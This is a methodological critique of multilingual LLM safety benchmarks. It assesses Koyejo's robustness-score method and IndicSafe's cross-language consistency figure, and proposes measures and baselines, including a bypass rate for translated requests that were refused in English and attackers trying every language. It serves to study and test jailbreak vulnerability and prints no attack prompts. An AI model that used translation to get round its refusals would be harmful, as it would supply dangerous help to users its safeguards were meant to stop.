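Koyejo tested the method by hiding some responses and predicting which were unsafe. The table compares the full method with two simpler predictors. One of these, the lookup, uses the unsafe response rate for the same prompt in the same language, averaged over the other data. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What was hidden | Full method | Lookup by prompt and language | Rate for each model |
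|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the responses | 0.939 | 0.894 | 0.701 |
| One whole language | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.701 |
| One whole model family | 0.834 | 0.863 | 0.500 |

The study's headline figure of 0.940 comes from pooling the random tests instead of averaging them. It is probably too optimistic for a new model, because the data used for fitting included the same models at other sampling settings, and changing those settings made little difference to the estimates.

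The 0.875 for a hidden language is more useful, since it suggests that an evaluator can partly predict which prompts will fail in an untested language. But the comparison with the lookup by prompt and language is uninformative, because the lookup has no data for a hidden language and its output there is arbitrary. A fairer baseline would have been the prompt's average rate in the other nine languages, which Koyejo did not test. The τ values could not have helped here either, because the method has none for a hidden language. With a whole model family hidden, the simple lookup did better than the full method.

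### How far to trust the estimates

The method assumes that a single robustness score can describe a model across all kinds of harm. The usual check compares the strongest pattern in the data with the second strongest, and Koyejo required a ratio above 3. The MultiJail responses fit the assumption well, with a ratio of 7.4, but the ratio for XSafety was only 3.3, so its estimates are less reliable.

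The selection of anchor prompts is less reliable. In simulations where half of the prompts had language-specific gaps and the gaps ran equally in both directions, only 4 percent of the chosen anchors were wrong. When all the gaps ran in the same direction, 60 percent were wrong, which is worse than choosing at random. With gaps resembling those in the real data, 27 percent were wrong. That last simulation took its gaps from the study's own estimates, so it can't fully confirm those estimates.

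Which prompts rank as "the worst" also depends partly on the choice of English as the reference language. Koyejo repeated the analysis with each of the other nine languages as the reference, and any two of the resulting lists of the 100 largest τ values typically shared about 55 entries, far more than chance would produce. The number of configurations that did worst in English stayed between 19 and 22.

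The three automated graders also disagreed more often about whether the response was safe in the 100 most extreme combinations (18 percent) than in the rest (10 percent). The study is more useful for finding prompts and translations that need a closer look than for publishing a precise τ for each one.

### What 12.8 percent agreement means

*IndicSafe* reports that only 12.8 percent of prompts received the same label in all 12 of its languages, and concludes that identical prompts lead to different safety judgements nearly 90 percent of the time. A different label in just one language is enough to count as disagreement, so the figure is much less alarming than it appears and does not show that changing the language almost always changes a model's safety.

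A prompt counts as consistent only if all 12 of a model's responses get the same label: safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. If a model refuses a request in 11 languages and gives a harmless answer in the twelfth, the prompt counts as inconsistent, even though no response was harmful. The labels also overlap, because the instructions allow human annotators to label a clear refusal "safe" although "refusal" is a separate label.

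Agreement among 12 labels would be low even if language had no effect. Suppose each response independently has an 85 percent chance of being labelled safe, whatever the language. The chance that all of them are safe is

0.85¹² = 0.14

or 14 percent, close to the reported figure. The result also depends heavily on the number of languages. With two languages, both responses would be safe 72 percent of the time, and with four, all would be safe 52 percent of the time.

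This calculation shows that the 12.8 percent figure can't be interpreted without a baseline. It doesn't show that language had no effect in *IndicSafe*, because only half of the study's responses were labelled safe and labels for the same prompt are not independent. To get a baseline, an evaluator could give the model each prompt 12 times in Hindi and count how often all 12 labels match. If they matched for 60 percent of prompts, language would be a major cause of disagreement, but if they matched for 15 percent, language would explain very little.

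Grading errors lower agreement further. In a review of 400 responses, the researchers found 33 unsafe ones labelled safe and 15 harmless ones labelled unsafe, an error rate of 12 percent. If each label had an independent 12 percent chance of being wrong, a model that behaved identically in all 12 languages would get 12 matching labels only about 22 percent of the time.

The test stopped every response at 200 tokens, which may also have created differences between languages because some scripts need more tokens than others for the same text. In one published example, the grader labelled a Kannada response ambiguous because it was incomplete. Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had high shares of ambiguous labels, and truncation could explain some of them.

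*IndicSafe* also gives each model a consistency score, from 58 percent for Mistral to 85 percent for Grok 3. These scores must be defined differently from the 12.8 percent figure, because ten scores of at least 58 can't average 12.8. Consistency also doesn't imply safety. Qwen 1.5 and Command A both scored 64 percent, but half of Qwen's responses were unsafe, compared with 13 percent of Command A's.

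A better measure would merge the labels into safe and unsafe, then report how often a prompt gets the same label in two languages, averaged over all pairs of languages. Unlike agreement across all 12 languages, this average does not automatically fall as the evaluator adds languages.

### Rankings and the choice of measure

Which of two models is safer can depend on the language. Neuwinger and colleagues found Olmo safer than Llama 3.3 on the English HarmBench prompts but less safe on the translated ones. Smaller reversals may be due to chance, so an evaluator who publishes a ranking should test how stable it is.

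*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) shows one way to test whether model rankings change between languages, using scores for text quality instead of safety. The researchers counted how many of the 15 pairs among six models changed order between two languages. They then shuffled the language labels many times to see how many reversals chance would produce. Rankings by grammar and fluency were mostly stable. Rankings by coherence had five reversals between Estonian and English, which was borderline significant (p = 0.05). For safety tests, an evaluator can also resample the prompts many times and report how often each model ranks first.

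The right measure and baseline depend on what the evaluator wants to learn. The evaluator should choose the main measure before seeing the results, since the choice can decide which model looks safer. Publishing the label for every prompt in every language lets readers calculate the other measures.

| Question | Measure | Fair baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Do speakers of a language get harmful help more often than English speakers? | Difference in unsafe response rates | English on matched prompts |
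| How often would a model give harmful help across all its users? | Mean weighted by each language's share of harmful requests | Another model with the same weights |
| Is any group of speakers poorly protected? | Rate in the worst language, confirmed on new prompts | Another model in the same languages |
| Does translation help someone whose request was refused? | Bypass rate | A second attempt or a paraphrase in English |
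| Can an attacker succeed by trying every language? | Share of prompts that succeed in at least one | The same number of attempts in English |
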